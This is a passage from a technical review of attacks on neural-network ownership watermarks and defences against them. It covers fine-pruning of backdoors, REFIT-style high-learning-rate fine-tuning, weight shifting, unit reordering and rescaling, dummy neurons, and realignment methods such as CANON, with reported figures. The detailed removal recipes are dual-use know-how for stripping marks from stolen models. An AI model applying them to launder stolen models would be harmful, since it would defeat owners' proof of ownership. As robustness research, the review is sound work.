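Someone who wants a smaller model may well prune channels again. In the example above, removing six more of the 36 channels raises the fraction to 0.53, which falls in the fourth interval and reads as "11". A thief could also add channels that the next layer ignores, changing the count but not the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that packing more bits into a layer makes the mark more fragile to structural changes, but they did not measure how fragile.

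They also concede that distillation, a form of model extraction, can remove the mark, but they think it takes so much data and computing power that the thief would do better to train a model from scratch. This underrates the value of the stolen model, which can label data that the thief could not label otherwise.

### Fine-pruning

Pruning becomes a more serious attack when the attacker chooses which neurons to delete by their activity and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) developed this method in *Fine-Pruning* as a defense against backdoors in networks trained by an outside company. Trigger-set watermarks are backdoors too, so a thief can use the same method against them.

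The user runs the network on clean inputs and records the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer, then removes the least active units one by one until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The first removals have little effect because those units respond to neither clean nor backdoor inputs. The next removals weaken the backdoor, which relies on units that are idle on clean inputs. Ordinary accuracy falls only after that. With the limit set at a 4% drop, pruning alone cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, of a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and of a traffic-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%.

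Someone who plants a backdoor can prepare for pruning. Liu and colleagues pruned the idle units of a clean network, trained the backdoor into the remaining units, and then put the idle ones back as decoys. A user who prunes this network deletes the decoys first. Pruning reduced the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% again only after ordinary accuracy had fallen by 55%.

Fine-tuning alone has a different weakness. It adjusts a unit's weights only if some input activates the unit, and clean inputs do not activate the idle units that carry an ordinary backdoor. Combining the two steps addresses both idle and active units, because pruning removes the idle ones, and fine-tuning on clean data then changes the active ones and restores lost accuracy. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after each treatment.

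| Backdoor | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Face, with decoys | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 90% | 42% | 37% |

Fine-pruning never reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign backdoor is harder to suppress because any wrong answer for a marked sign counts as a success.

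Watermarks have held up better than these backdoors in tests run by the watermarks' designers. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning lowered both watermark accuracy and ordinary accuracy, and that fine-tuning then restored both. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) trains the model to use the same internal features for the watermark and the task, much as the decoy trick does. At the settings most favourable to the attacker, about 20% of the watermark remained when the model's performance began to fall.

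According to the paper, 20% is enough to prove ownership, but Lee and colleagues thought that several models with this mark scored too low even before an attack. Lukas and colleagues measured thresholds for the scheme of 5.2% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on ImageNet. These support the paper's view, at least for an owner who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation.

There is less reason to expect the pruning step to help an attacker remove weight watermarks, since the mark need not sit in idle units. *RIGA* (2019), a scheme of this type, survived fine-pruning about as well as fine-tuning alone. The paper also cites earlier work which found that an attacker who sets the learning rate properly does not need to prune, even against trigger-set watermarks.

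## When is fine-tuning a serious test, and when is it trivial?

Fine-tuning changes a model through thousands of steps. If the steps are small enough, the model and its watermark barely change. Larger steps on the same images can remove watermarks that survived the smaller ones.

### Why gentle fine-tuning changes so little

In the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, each step computes the model's loss (a measure of its mistakes) on a small batch of images. It also computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with each weight. The step then moves the weights θ against the gradient g, scaled by the learning rate η:

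θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

After T steps, the weights can be no further from their starting point than

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ η × T × G,

where G is the average length of the gradient. The real distance is usually smaller, because steps in different directions partly cancel.

For a trained model, G is small. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the score of the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class. An untrained model with ten classes has p near 0.1, so the gradient is about −0.9. A trained model with p = 0.99 has a gradient of −0.01, which is 90 times weaker. The gradient of every weight depends on this signal, so images that the model already classifies correctly and confidently barely change its weights. Training on them also doesn't target the model's secret answers, which therefore change only as a side effect.

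CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 epochs in batches of 100 take 10,000 steps. η × T is then 10 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 500 at 0.05, so the higher rate lets the weights move up to 50 times as far for the same G.

A higher learning rate can also increase G. Take a single weight whose loss is 50θ², with its minimum at zero. The gradient is 100θ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − 100η. At a rate of 0.001 the factor is 0.9, and the weight settles towards the minimum. At 0.05 the factor is −4, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum, four times as far out, where the gradient is four times as large. In a real network, a high rate can similarly move the weights out of the region where training left them. Further training on ordinary images then restores ordinary accuracy but not the secret answers, which those images don't teach.

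### Repeating Adi's test at higher rates

Chen and colleagues suspected that watermarks had survived earlier fine-tuning tests because the learning rates were too low. They marked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with Adi's abstract images and fine-tuned all the layers, as Adi and colleagues had done. The original test used a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial training rate. Chen and colleagues started at 0.00001 and doubled the rate every 20 epochs, which was as long as the entire original attack.

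Very little had changed by the time the learning rate reached about 0.001. Effects became noticeable near 0.005, and removing the watermark took a still higher rate. The experiment gave similar results with 20% of the training images and with all of them. In the run on all the images, the 0.001 stage alone involved about as much fine-tuning as Adi's test, measured as learning rate times steps. The earlier stages together added about the same amount, so by the end of that stage the model had received about twice as much fine-tuning as in Adi's test.

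After each doubling, accuracy on ordinary images dipped and then recovered over the next 20 epochs, while watermark accuracy kept falling. A thief can therefore choose the rate without the secret key, by picking a starting rate that clearly lowers accuracy on ordinary images in the first few steps and then checking that this accuracy has recovered by the end.

REFIT, the attack that Chen and colleagues built on this finding, typically starts at a rate of 0.05 and lowers it by 10% every 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps the rates add up to about 220, compared with 10 in Adi's test. The attacker doesn't know the secret inputs or which scheme produced them. Chen and colleagues tried it on four kinds of trigger-set watermark:

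- ordinary images stamped with the word "TEST", as in Zhang's content scheme
- Adi's abstract images
- exponential weighting, which gives ordinary training images wrong labels and shrinks the model's small weights while it learns them, so that the mark depends on the large ones
- adversarial frontier stitching, which slightly alters images so that they fool the classifier or nearly do, then trains it to give their true class

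All the watermarks started at 100% accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested ten unmarked models to set the decision thresholds, which were 20% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100. For frontier stitching they used 58%, because an unmarked model gets about half of those images right. The 20% threshold is slightly easier for an attacker to get below than the 15% that Lukas and colleagues measured for Adi's scheme, but it would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked model in a thousand.

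With 80% of the training data, REFIT brought every watermark below its threshold and slightly raised the accuracy of all eight models. Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10 is typical, with the model's ordinary accuracy rising from 93.63% to 93.93%. The fine-tuning procedures from earlier papers left watermark accuracy above 95%.

Training a new CIFAR-10 model from scratch on the same 80% of the data gave 93.01% accuracy, though, so a thief would gain very little by stealing the marked model. With 20% of the data, training from scratch gave 87.40%, while REFIT gave between 91.19% and 92.85%, depending on the mark. Stealing the model helps a thief more in this case, but removing the mark now lowers its accuracy by up to 2.4 points.

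### Forgetting the mark but not the task

The attack reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. The table shows accuracy on ordinary inputs for that dataset after the attack had pushed every watermark below its threshold. The last two columns show the results when the remedies that Chen and colleagues developed for attackers with little data are added.

| Watermark | Before the attack | 80% of the data | 20% of the data | 20%, with weight protection | 20%, with unlabelled images |
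|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images | 73.83% | 74.23% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 71.97% |
| Adi's abstract images | 73.37% | 73.61% | 68.55% | 69.91% | 71.02% |
| Exponential weighting | 74.95% | 74.98% | 69.00% | 70.63% | 73.48% |
| Frontier stitching | 73.14% | 73.56% | 71.16% | 71.46% | 71.67% |

Chen and colleagues describe the loss with 20% of the data as up to 5 points, but the loss for exponential weighting is 5.95 points. That attack would have failed under Lee and colleagues' five-point limit without a remedy.

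The first remedy, elastic weight consolidation, comes from research on networks that forget old tasks when they learn new ones. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that matter to the old task:

L = L₀ + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, θᵢ* is the weight's value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's answers are to that weight. Suppose λ is 20 and two weights, with Fisher information of 1 and 0.01, each move by 0.1. The penalties are 0.1 and 0.001, so the second weight is much freer to move.

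The attacker calculates F from ordinary images alone, without access to the secret inputs. Weights that matter for classifying ordinary images get a high F and stay near their old values. Weights that matter mainly for the secret answers get a low F, so fine-tuning can change them. This separation is imperfect because some weights serve both purposes, but the method recovered up to 3 points on CIFAR-100. Even estimating F from 100 images helped by about 1 point.

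The second remedy adds freely available unlabelled images. The attacker labels them with the stolen model and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled photographs from STL-10, or a shrunken version of ImageNet. Many of the images fit none of the model's classes, so their labels are meaningless, but training on them still makes the fine-tuned model behave like the original. They kept only the stolen model's top answer for each image. When they used its full output scores instead, more of the watermark tended to survive.

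They also tried the attack with no labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the model marked with stamped images lost 0.7 points and the one with Adi's mark lost 3.2. On CIFAR-100, the model with Adi's mark lost 6.6 points, which is over the limit.

Removing a watermark lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On a 500-class version of ImageNet, with 10% of the training data, using REFIT without remedies lowered accuracy by about 9 points for most of the watermarks. Using both remedies together cut the loss to between 2.6 and 5.9 points.

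Adi's retraining experiment on STL-10 had left 72 of the 100 planned answers in place. With the higher rate, REFIT brought the same kind of mark below the 20% threshold. Its accuracy on STL-10 was 82.83%, compared with 82.89% for fine-tuning done without regard to the mark.

Chen and colleagues also gave fine-pruning the same learning-rate schedule. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 data, it reached 91.10%, against 90.82% for fine-tuning alone. On CIFAR-100, fine-pruning reached 67.34% and fine-tuning alone 67.83%. In these experiments the result depended mainly on the learning rate, and pruning first made almost no difference.

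### Fine-tuning 55 marked models

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all 55 of their watermarked models, including those from the eight schemes whose inventors had already run such a test. They trained for ten epochs on the attacker's half of the test images, plus images from another dataset that the stolen model had labelled. After exploratory runs, they set the learning rate to 0.01 for handwritten digits, 0.0001 for TinyImageNet and 0.0005 for most of the rest.

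These learning rates are lower than REFIT's, but the two aren't comparable because Lee and colleagues used Adam, a training method that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, even when its gradient is tiny. As a result, a trained model's small gradients limit changes to its weights much less than they would under plain gradient descent.

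The attack brought 19 of the 55 models below 10% watermark accuracy, and 36 below 80%, while reducing utility by at most five points. The count of 36 overstates the damage because it includes marks such as Adi's on CIFAR-10, which fell to 60% but stayed far above its threshold of about 15%. If the hand calculation for 100 independent secret inputs sets the threshold for each dataset, about 17 models lose their mark. This figure is rough because the calculation fails for some schemes whose inputs share one answer.

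Results varied widely between schemes. On CIFAR-10, DeepSigns fell to 8% and exponential weighting to 1%, while Zhang's noise and unrelated images stayed above 99%. The unrelated images kept at least 92% on all five datasets. Lee and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a secret image before the model changed its answer. The noise and unrelated images needed larger changes than the secret images of two weaker schemes. They also suggest that using a single planned answer for every secret input makes the watermark easier for the model to generalise and so harder to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's stamped images also share one answer, and they fell to 24.54% on CIFAR-10.

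An adaptive attacker did better against the two strongest schemes by adding imitations of the secret inputs, with random wrong labels, to the fine-tuning data. The noise mark on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.14% after ordinary fine-tuning to 3.78% after the adaptive attack, and the unrelated-image mark fell from 99.10% to 17.26%.

On traffic signs, the watermark based on unrelated images survived even this attack, with 99.77% accuracy. Lee and colleagues traced the attack's failure to the extra pictures that the stolen model had labelled. When they left those pictures out, watermark accuracy fell to 0% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Labels from a watermarked model can evidently help preserve its watermark, so a thief who uses REFIT's second remedy runs some risk of keeping the watermark.

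### Pushing the weights with a penalty

A high learning rate is one way to move a model whose gradients are small. Another is to add a new source of gradient, as *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang et al., 2019) does. Its attack starts by training the stolen model with an L2 penalty, λΣθ², which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. At learning rate η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, even if the model makes no mistakes on the training images.

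The attack is based on the idea that the secret inputs are outliers, which the model can only memorise by overfitting. The penalty shrinks the model's weights. Training on ordinary images counteracts this for the weights those images need, but not for weights that serve only the secret answers. The penalty removed the watermark but also reduced ordinary accuracy, so the attackers then fine-tuned the model without the penalty to restore accuracy. Neither phase used true labels, because the stolen model labelled all the images.

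The attack took much less time than training the marked models. On CIFAR-10 it took 20 minutes for stamped or noisy images and 33 for abstract ones, while training had taken between 112 and 178 minutes. On CIFAR-100 the attack took 10 minutes, compared with 203 for training. Shafieinejad and colleagues timed the attack until it matched the accuracy of their model extraction attack, which on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 to 3.7 points below that of the marked model. Longer fine-tuning could raise the accuracy.

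Two features of the experiment helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had as many images as the owner, although without labels. The experimenters also used watermark accuracy to decide when to stop the attack, which a thief without the secret inputs couldn't do. They propose a detector that a thief could use to check whether a mark is still present, but it was right only 74% of the time on average.

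The attack was tested only on trigger-set watermarks. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not affect a watermark like Uchida's, because each bit depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the weights.

### Does REFIT depend on a lucky learning rate?

In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) object that REFIT depends heavily on a carefully designed learning-rate schedule, which may not carry over to other models. They reran REFIT with elastic weight consolidation at three starting learning rates. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training data. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then watermark accuracy.

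| Watermark | Ordinary accuracy before | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped images | 91.31% | 90.60% / 96% | 89.11% / 37% | 87.02% / 4% |
| Noise | 90.64% | 90.39% / 83% | 89.23% / 9% | 87.84% / 2% |
| Unrelated images | 91.69% | 89.85% / 100% | 88.74% / 35% | 87.53% / 22% |

The learning rate matters, but all nine attacks stayed within the five-point limit. At 0.005, the stamped and noise marks had almost disappeared, and only the unrelated images still produced enough planned answers to stay above REFIT's 20% threshold.

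REFIT removed watermarks less effectively on handwritten digits. With 20% of the data and a learning rate of 0.005, 49% of the noise watermark and 58% of the unrelated watermark remained. But both models were more accurate after the attack than before it. Chen and colleagues propose that a learning rate is too low if it causes no damage at first, so by their rule the attacker should have tried a higher one.

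Liu and colleagues also ran REFIT with a different optimizer, RMSProp, which scales its steps much as Adam does. Their learning rate of 0.005 is therefore not equivalent to REFIT's 0.005, and they didn't try REFIT's own optimizer with its usual starting rate of 0.05. They also left out the unlabelled images.

Their own attack, WILD, covers random rectangles of the training images with noise, on the theory that most watermarks hide part of a picture. It then fine-tunes the model to produce similar internal features for the covered and uncovered versions. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 data, one version of WILD reduced the unrelated mark to 14% while keeping an ordinary accuracy of 89.06%. At learning rates of 0.003 and 0.005, REFIT removed less of the mark and kept less accuracy. At 0.001, it kept slightly more accuracy than WILD but left the mark intact. WILD's user must also choose how strongly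 to penalize feature differences, and Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can try many values and keep the best.

The objection partly applies to REFIT's published results. Chen and colleagues found that a starting rate of 0.05 worked fairly well everywhere, but they tuned the rate for each scheme and dataset to get their best figures. The best rates for stamped images ranged from 0.03 on CIFAR-10 to 0.004 on the 500-class ImageNet task. A thief with one stolen model and no secret key might choose a worse rate and lose more accuracy.

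This sensitivity is a reason to test a watermark at more rates. Testing only the rate in the table's first column would have shown all three marks surviving fine-tuning. At three times that rate, the noise mark was gone, and the other two had lost over 60% of their planned answers.

### NeuralMark

NeuralMark, the scheme in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (AAAI 2026), is a recent weight watermark tested at a learning rate of 0.001. It builds on Uchida's method. The owner draws a random secret matrix and hashes it into 256 bits, and nobody can recover the matrix from them. These bits are the message, and they also select the weights that carry it. The owner lays the bits along the layer's weights, repeating them as needed, and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds of this, about one weight in 16 remains. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and writes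 the message into the averages with Uchida's method.

The AAAI paper sets a strict decision threshold of 88.29%, so at least 227 of the 256 bits must match. The probability of that happening by chance is below 1 in 2¹²⁸. An owner who accepted a 5% risk of a false accusation would need a threshold of only about 55%. The strict threshold makes the watermark easier to defeat, since an attacker needs to flip only 30 bits to bring a perfect match below it.

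In the preprint of *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, the main fine-tuning test retrains every layer on a new task for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. This matches the middle stage of the original training, which ran at 0.01 for 100 epochs, 0.001 for 50 and 0.0001 for the last 50. NeuralMark kept all its watermark bits in every case.

This test is considerably harder than Adi's. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 images takes about 78,000 steps, so the learning rate times the number of steps is about 78, compared with 10 in Adi's test. The gradients are also larger at first, because the model has a new task and a randomly initialised output layer. But the three rival schemes, including Uchida's from 2017, also stayed above 88.3%, so this test gives no reason to prefer the new scheme.

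The published version gives more prominence to a variant that retrains only the marked layer and the output layer, which concentrates the changes where the mark is. When one model was moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 this way, Uchida's mark fell to 70%, while NeuralMark's stayed at 100%. But NeuralMark's attacked model classified only 49.77% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 71.67% when all the layers could change, so a thief would have no reason to choose this variant.

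The most informative fine-tuning result comes from a side experiment in the preprint on whether averaging the weights helps. With averaging, a model moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, the highest used in training, kept 96.87% of its watermark bits and had an accuracy of 91.25%. Without averaging, it kept 81.64% of the bits, which is below the threshold. Averaging probably helps because fine-tuning moves individual weights in directions unrelated to the message, and these movements partly cancel when averaged.

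A related test uses higher learning rates, but the attacker also embeds a second watermark while retraining the model for the new task. At 0.01, 92.18% of NeuralMark's bits still matched, and the model's accuracy was about 2 points lower than at 0.001. Only 62.10% of the bits in Uchida's watermark matched. At 0.1, the match for NeuralMark fell to 50.78%, no better than chance, but accuracy also fell to 75.2%. The paper counts this as a failed attack because the model is no longer useful.

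The tests include no learning rate between 0.01 and 0.1, where a successful attack is most likely. At 0.01, the mark is only about 4 percentage points above its threshold, and accuracy has fallen by less than half of the five points allowed. A rate of 0.02 or 0.03 might remove the mark and stay within that limit. The rate also appears to stay fixed throughout each attack, whereas REFIT starts with a high rate and then lowers it so that the model can recover. All the fine-tuning tests also switch to a new task, so they don't cover a thief who retrains the model on the original task at a high rate to offer the same service as the owner.

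## What defeats watermarks stored in a model's weights?

Pruning and light fine-tuning leave every weight in its original position in the file, which is where the owner's procedure reads it. But very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. A thief can switch from one set to another without any training, and this may destroy a watermark that the owner reads from the weights.

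These attacks don't change the model's answers, so the usual limit on utility loss doesn't protect against them. They also can't harm a trigger-set watermark, because the model still gives the planned answers to the secret inputs.

### Same answers, different weights

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units are ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their incoming weights are 2 and −1, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 5, so the output is

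3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x).

The owner reads a bit by multiplying the incoming weights (2, −1) by the matching entries of the secret row (1, 1) and adding the products. The sum is 2 − 1 = +1, so the bit is 1.

Now multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 0.25 and its outgoing weight by 4. The output becomes

12 · ReLU(0.5x) + 5 · ReLU(−x).

Both networks give 6 at x = 1 and 5 at x = −1. They agree on every other input too, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so the two factors cancel. But the owner now reads 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the bit is 0. Unlike shrinking all the weights uniformly, this rescaling can flip the bit because the factor differs from unit to unit.

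The other symmetry is the order of the units. Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. The row (1, 1) weights both units equally, so its bit doesn't change. But with the row (1, 3), the reading is 2 − 3 = −1 before the swap and −1 + 6 = 5 after it. A layer with 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent orders.

### Reordering and weight shifting

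Lukas and colleagues attacked DeepSigns by reordering units, which they call feature permutation. In its weight-watermark form, DeepSigns records a layer's average activations on secret images and multiplies them by a secret matrix, much as Uchida's scheme does with weights. Each column of the matrix corresponds to one unit, so after reordering, the owner multiplies the activations by the wrong columns. DeepSigns was the only one of the 11 schemes they tested that failed against this attack.

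Because reordering has no downside for the attacker, Lukas and colleagues also applied it whenever they tested attacks that alter the model's inputs. Their results therefore show DeepSigns failing against these attacks too, although reordering alone was enough to remove the watermark.

Uchida's mark survived reordering in their study, and it also survived every other attack that modifies the model, with one exception. The exception was weight shifting, which they designed for this scheme and a similar one called DeepMarks. They started from the fact that reversing the sign of every weight in the marked layer would make every bit wrong, but would also ruin the model. Weight shifting is a milder version. It subtracts a multiple λ of the average filter W̄ from each filter Wᵢ:

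Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ − λW̄.

The average of the new filters is

W̄′ = W̄ − λW̄ = (1 − λ)W̄.

In Uchida's scheme, the owner reads the bits from this average, so every sum is multiplied by 1 − λ. The toy sum of 0.425 from the first section falls to 0.0425 at λ = 0.9, reaches zero at λ = 1, and changes sign above that. The attack also adds a little random noise to the filters, which can flip bits whose sums are close to zero. Fine-tuning then restores the model's accuracy, but nothing in ordinary training images pushes the weights to restore the mark.

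The model can recover because the average filter is small. If the weights of 64 filters were independent and centred on zero, subtracting the whole average would remove only 1/64, or 1.6%, of their total squared size. The mark makes the average somewhat larger, but subtracting it is still a modest change. Pruning half the weights removes several times as much and flips practically none of the mark's bits. Whether the mark survives therefore depends much more on the direction of a change than on its size, and pruning isn't specific to the direction that carries the mark.

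The attack hides the mark best when about half the bits are wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by making λ too large. A message with all 100 bits reversed is as unlikely to occur by chance as one with all 100 correct, and an owner who checks for reversal can still recognise the model.

### Three changes, nine schemes

*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combined reordering and rescaling with a third change, sign flipping. Many networks follow a convolutional layer with a normalisation layer, which subtracts a stored average from each unit's output and multiplies the result by a stored scale factor. If a thief flips the signs of a unit's weights, stored average and scale factor together, the flips cancel out.

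They applied all three changes at random throughout models carrying nine different weight watermarks, using no data and no knowledge of the schemes. According to their summary of earlier work, neither pruning nor fine-tuning had broken any of the nine. The table shows the percentage of bits that the owner read wrongly after each change, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Scheme | What carries the mark | Rescaling | Reordering | Sign flips | All three |
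|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Average filter | 46.88 | 54.38 | 66.25 | 50.63 |
| RIGA | Weights, read by a small trained network | 44.18 | 33.66 | 52.03 | 49.78 |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of scale factors in an image generator | 0 | 46.88 | 50 | 52.46 |
| Greedy Residuals | Signs of averages over large weights | 2.73 | 47.66 | 51.95 | 52.34 |
| Lottery Verification | Pattern of pruned weights, read as a QR code | 0 | 48.39 | 0 | 48.39 |
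| DeepSigns | Average activations | 47.50 | 51.88 | 59.38 | 50.63 |
| IPR-IC | Signs of activations in a captioning model | 0 | 48.13 | 50 | 51.25 |
| DeepIPR | Scale factors computed from a secret "passport" | 48.28 | 50.43 | 50 | 52.15 |
| Passport-Aware | The same, in a separate branch | 22.05 | 50.54 | 44.77 | 51.73 |

None of the models lost any performance. The classifier with Uchida's mark, for example, had an accuracy of 91.55% before and after the attack.

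Rescaling does not affect marks that depend only on signs, and Lottery Verification also survives sign flips because it depends only on which weights are missing. Reordering is the most general of the three changes. It alone was enough to defeat every scheme except RIGA, by the thresholds the same group later measured. RIGA's threshold allowed up to 42.74% wrong bits, and reordering produced only 33.66%.

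The two passport schemes have a second safeguard. The owner replaces the normalisation layers with secret ones and checks that the model still works, as only the owner's model should. The attack defeated this check too, reducing DeepIPR's accuracy with the secret passport from 67.89% to 0.30% without changing its accuracy in ordinary use.

Some of these attacks also work without ReLU. Rescaling fails on the captioning model's tanh units, but sign flips still cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

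The result for Uchida's mark seems to contradict Lukas and colleagues, who found that it survived reordering. The likely explanation, from de Sousa Trias and colleagues, is that the effect depends on which layer the thief reorders. Uchida's average doesn't depend on the order of the filters in the marked layer. But each of the 576 averaged weights belongs to one of the 64 channels from the previous layer. Reordering that earlier layer rearranges the channels inside every filter, so the 576 numbers no longer line up with the secret matrix. DeepSigns has the opposite weakness and fails when the thief reorders the marked layer itself. The two findings on Uchida's mark are compatible if Lukas and colleagues reordered only the marked layer and Yan and colleagues reordered the others too.

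When de Sousa Trias and colleagues reordered every layer of two image classifiers, the owner could read only 49% and 55% of the bits in Uchida's watermark correctly. The classifiers' error rates stayed at 11.86% and 10.14%. The same two watermarks had survived pruning and fine-tuning with no wrong bits.

### Adding units that change nothing

Uchida and colleagues suspected in 2017 that rebuilding a network in a different shape could be a severe attack. Yan, Pan and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) by adding "dummy neurons", extra units that don't change the model's answers.

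The simplest dummy neuron has outgoing weights of zero, which makes it easy to spot. Less obvious ones work in groups, such as two units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, which always cancel. An attacker can also split an existing unit, so that one with an outgoing weight of 3 becomes two copies with outgoing weights of 1 and 2. Reordering and rescaling the units then makes the additions harder to find.

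Adding units to a network can stop the procedure that reads the watermark from running. If the layer before Uchida's marked layer gains three units, the list of averaged weights grows from 576 entries to 603 and no longer fits the secret matrix. Eight of the nine schemes failed in this way.

A failure like that is arguably just a software error, so Yan and colleagues helped the owner by shrinking the layer back to its original size before reading the mark, removing the units with the smallest weights. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% more units was still enough to push the share of wrong bits over the threshold. They thought Lottery Verification would hold up better than the other schemes if its reading procedure handled the extra units properly.

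Yan and colleagues also tried the attack on DeepJudge, which adds no watermark but compares two models, partly by the outputs of their hidden layers. After the same trimming, units with zero weights and cancelling groups pushed all four hidden-layer distances above the limits for classifying a model as a copy. Split units left all four well within the limits. By these figures, DeepJudge would still have identified the copy with split units, although Yan and colleagues describe it as failing under the attack.

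### Putting the units back

An owner can try to undo the changes before reading the mark. De Sousa Trias and colleagues match each unit in the original model to the suspect model's unit whose weights point in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity. A unit that has only moved to a new position scores exactly 1 against the original. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change this score, but multiplying the weights for different incoming channels by different numbers can.

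The method restored the watermarks after an attacker reordered the model's units, even when the attacker had also added noise or had pruned, fine-tuned or quantised the model. The fine-tuning was light, at most 5% as long as the original training. A harsher attack would make the units harder to match.

Realignment is much harder without the original model. Yan and colleagues (2023) considered a defender who knows exactly how their attack works but lacks the original. This defender can find units whose incoming weights are proportional, merge them, and delete any whose contributions cancel. The procedure removed all the dummy neurons, but none of the nine marks became readable. The defender still didn't know how the attacker had rescaled the remaining units, and the network's outputs don't reveal it. They argue that an owner with the original model could recover both the order and the scales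 of the units.

In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that they can fully reverse the attack. Their method, CANON, runs the suspect model on probe inputs and looks for units that respond in proportion to one another. It merges the duplicates and drops groups that cancel out, then updates every later layer that uses their output. This last step is needed because branches and shortcuts in modern networks can feed one layer's output to several others.

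They tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four types of image classifier, with five versions of the attack. The attacks enlarged layers by at least 20%, and included reordering and rescaling by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. In every case, CANON restored the watermark accuracy to its value before the attack without changing the model's ordinary accuracy. It usually took about ten seconds, and it made no unnecessary changes to marked models that had not been attacked. All the models were trained on handwritten digits, but this matters less than it would in a fine-tuning test, because the attack depends on the network's structure and not on the content of the images.

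The paper presents CANON as working without the original model, but the perfect scores come from a check that matches the repaired weights to the original ones, allowing for reordering and rescaling. The paper also reports watermark accuracies for a fallback check, used when this match is unavailable or fails. For eight of the nine schemes, those accuracies range from 33% to 61%, no better than the attacked models' scores. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues found in 2023. Without the original model, the extra units can be removed, but the mark generally can't be read.

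RIGA is the exception, with fallback scores between 90% and 99%. Its reader is a trained network, which may tolerate changes that defeat a fixed matrix, or may produce the owner's message too readily. Running the same repair and reading procedure on unmarked models would distinguish between these explanations.

Needing the original model is not a serious practical problem, since the owner normally has it. But if thousands of a suspect model's weights match the original's after reordering and rescaling, that match is strong evidence of copying even without the watermark, because two independently trained networks would hardly agree weight by weight. The watermark then mainly helps to show who owned the original. Realignment also requires a new threshold for what score counts as proof. Searching for the best match between two models could raise an innocent model's score, so the owner should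 run the same search on unmarked models before setting the threshold.

### Marks designed with symmetries in mind

Some recent schemes try to make the mark independent of the order and scale of the weights. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores the mark in certain frequency components of the filters, which describe how quickly the weights vary across a filter. The paper proves that these components stay stable during training and change predictably when someone rescales or reorders the weights. In its reordering test, the owner detected the mark every time in networks trained on four datasets.

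That test shuffled the filters in the marked part of the network. Uchida's average also survives shuffling the marked layer's filters, so reordering the filters in the preceding layer would be a more demanding test. The paper's guarantees cover fine-tuning, rescaling and reordering, but not added units.

*MeMark*, the scheme for spiking networks, relies on realignment instead. Reordering the units made its key unusable, although the model's outputs changed by less than 0.000003. The owner then matched units by how they responded to inputs and translated the key to their new positions. With this realignment, at most 3.1% of the bits were wrong after reordering was combined with light fine-tuning, pruning at up to 90% or a longer 800-step stress test. Rescaling did not damage the mark when the attacker also rescaled each unit's firing threshold, but without that adjustment it changed the model's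 behaviour. Changing the number of units did more damage, leaving 56.2% of the bits wrong when the owner read the mark directly.

A different approach uses the symmetries to carry the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes this for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply their input by one matrix, W_Q, to get "queries" and by another, W_K, to get "keys", but use only the products of queries with keys. For any invertible matrix P, replacing W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K(Pᵀ)⁻¹ leaves those products unchanged, because P and its inverse cancel. (Models that encode word positions by rotating the queries and keys allow a narrower choice of P.) Transformers also allow reordering at four or more levels.

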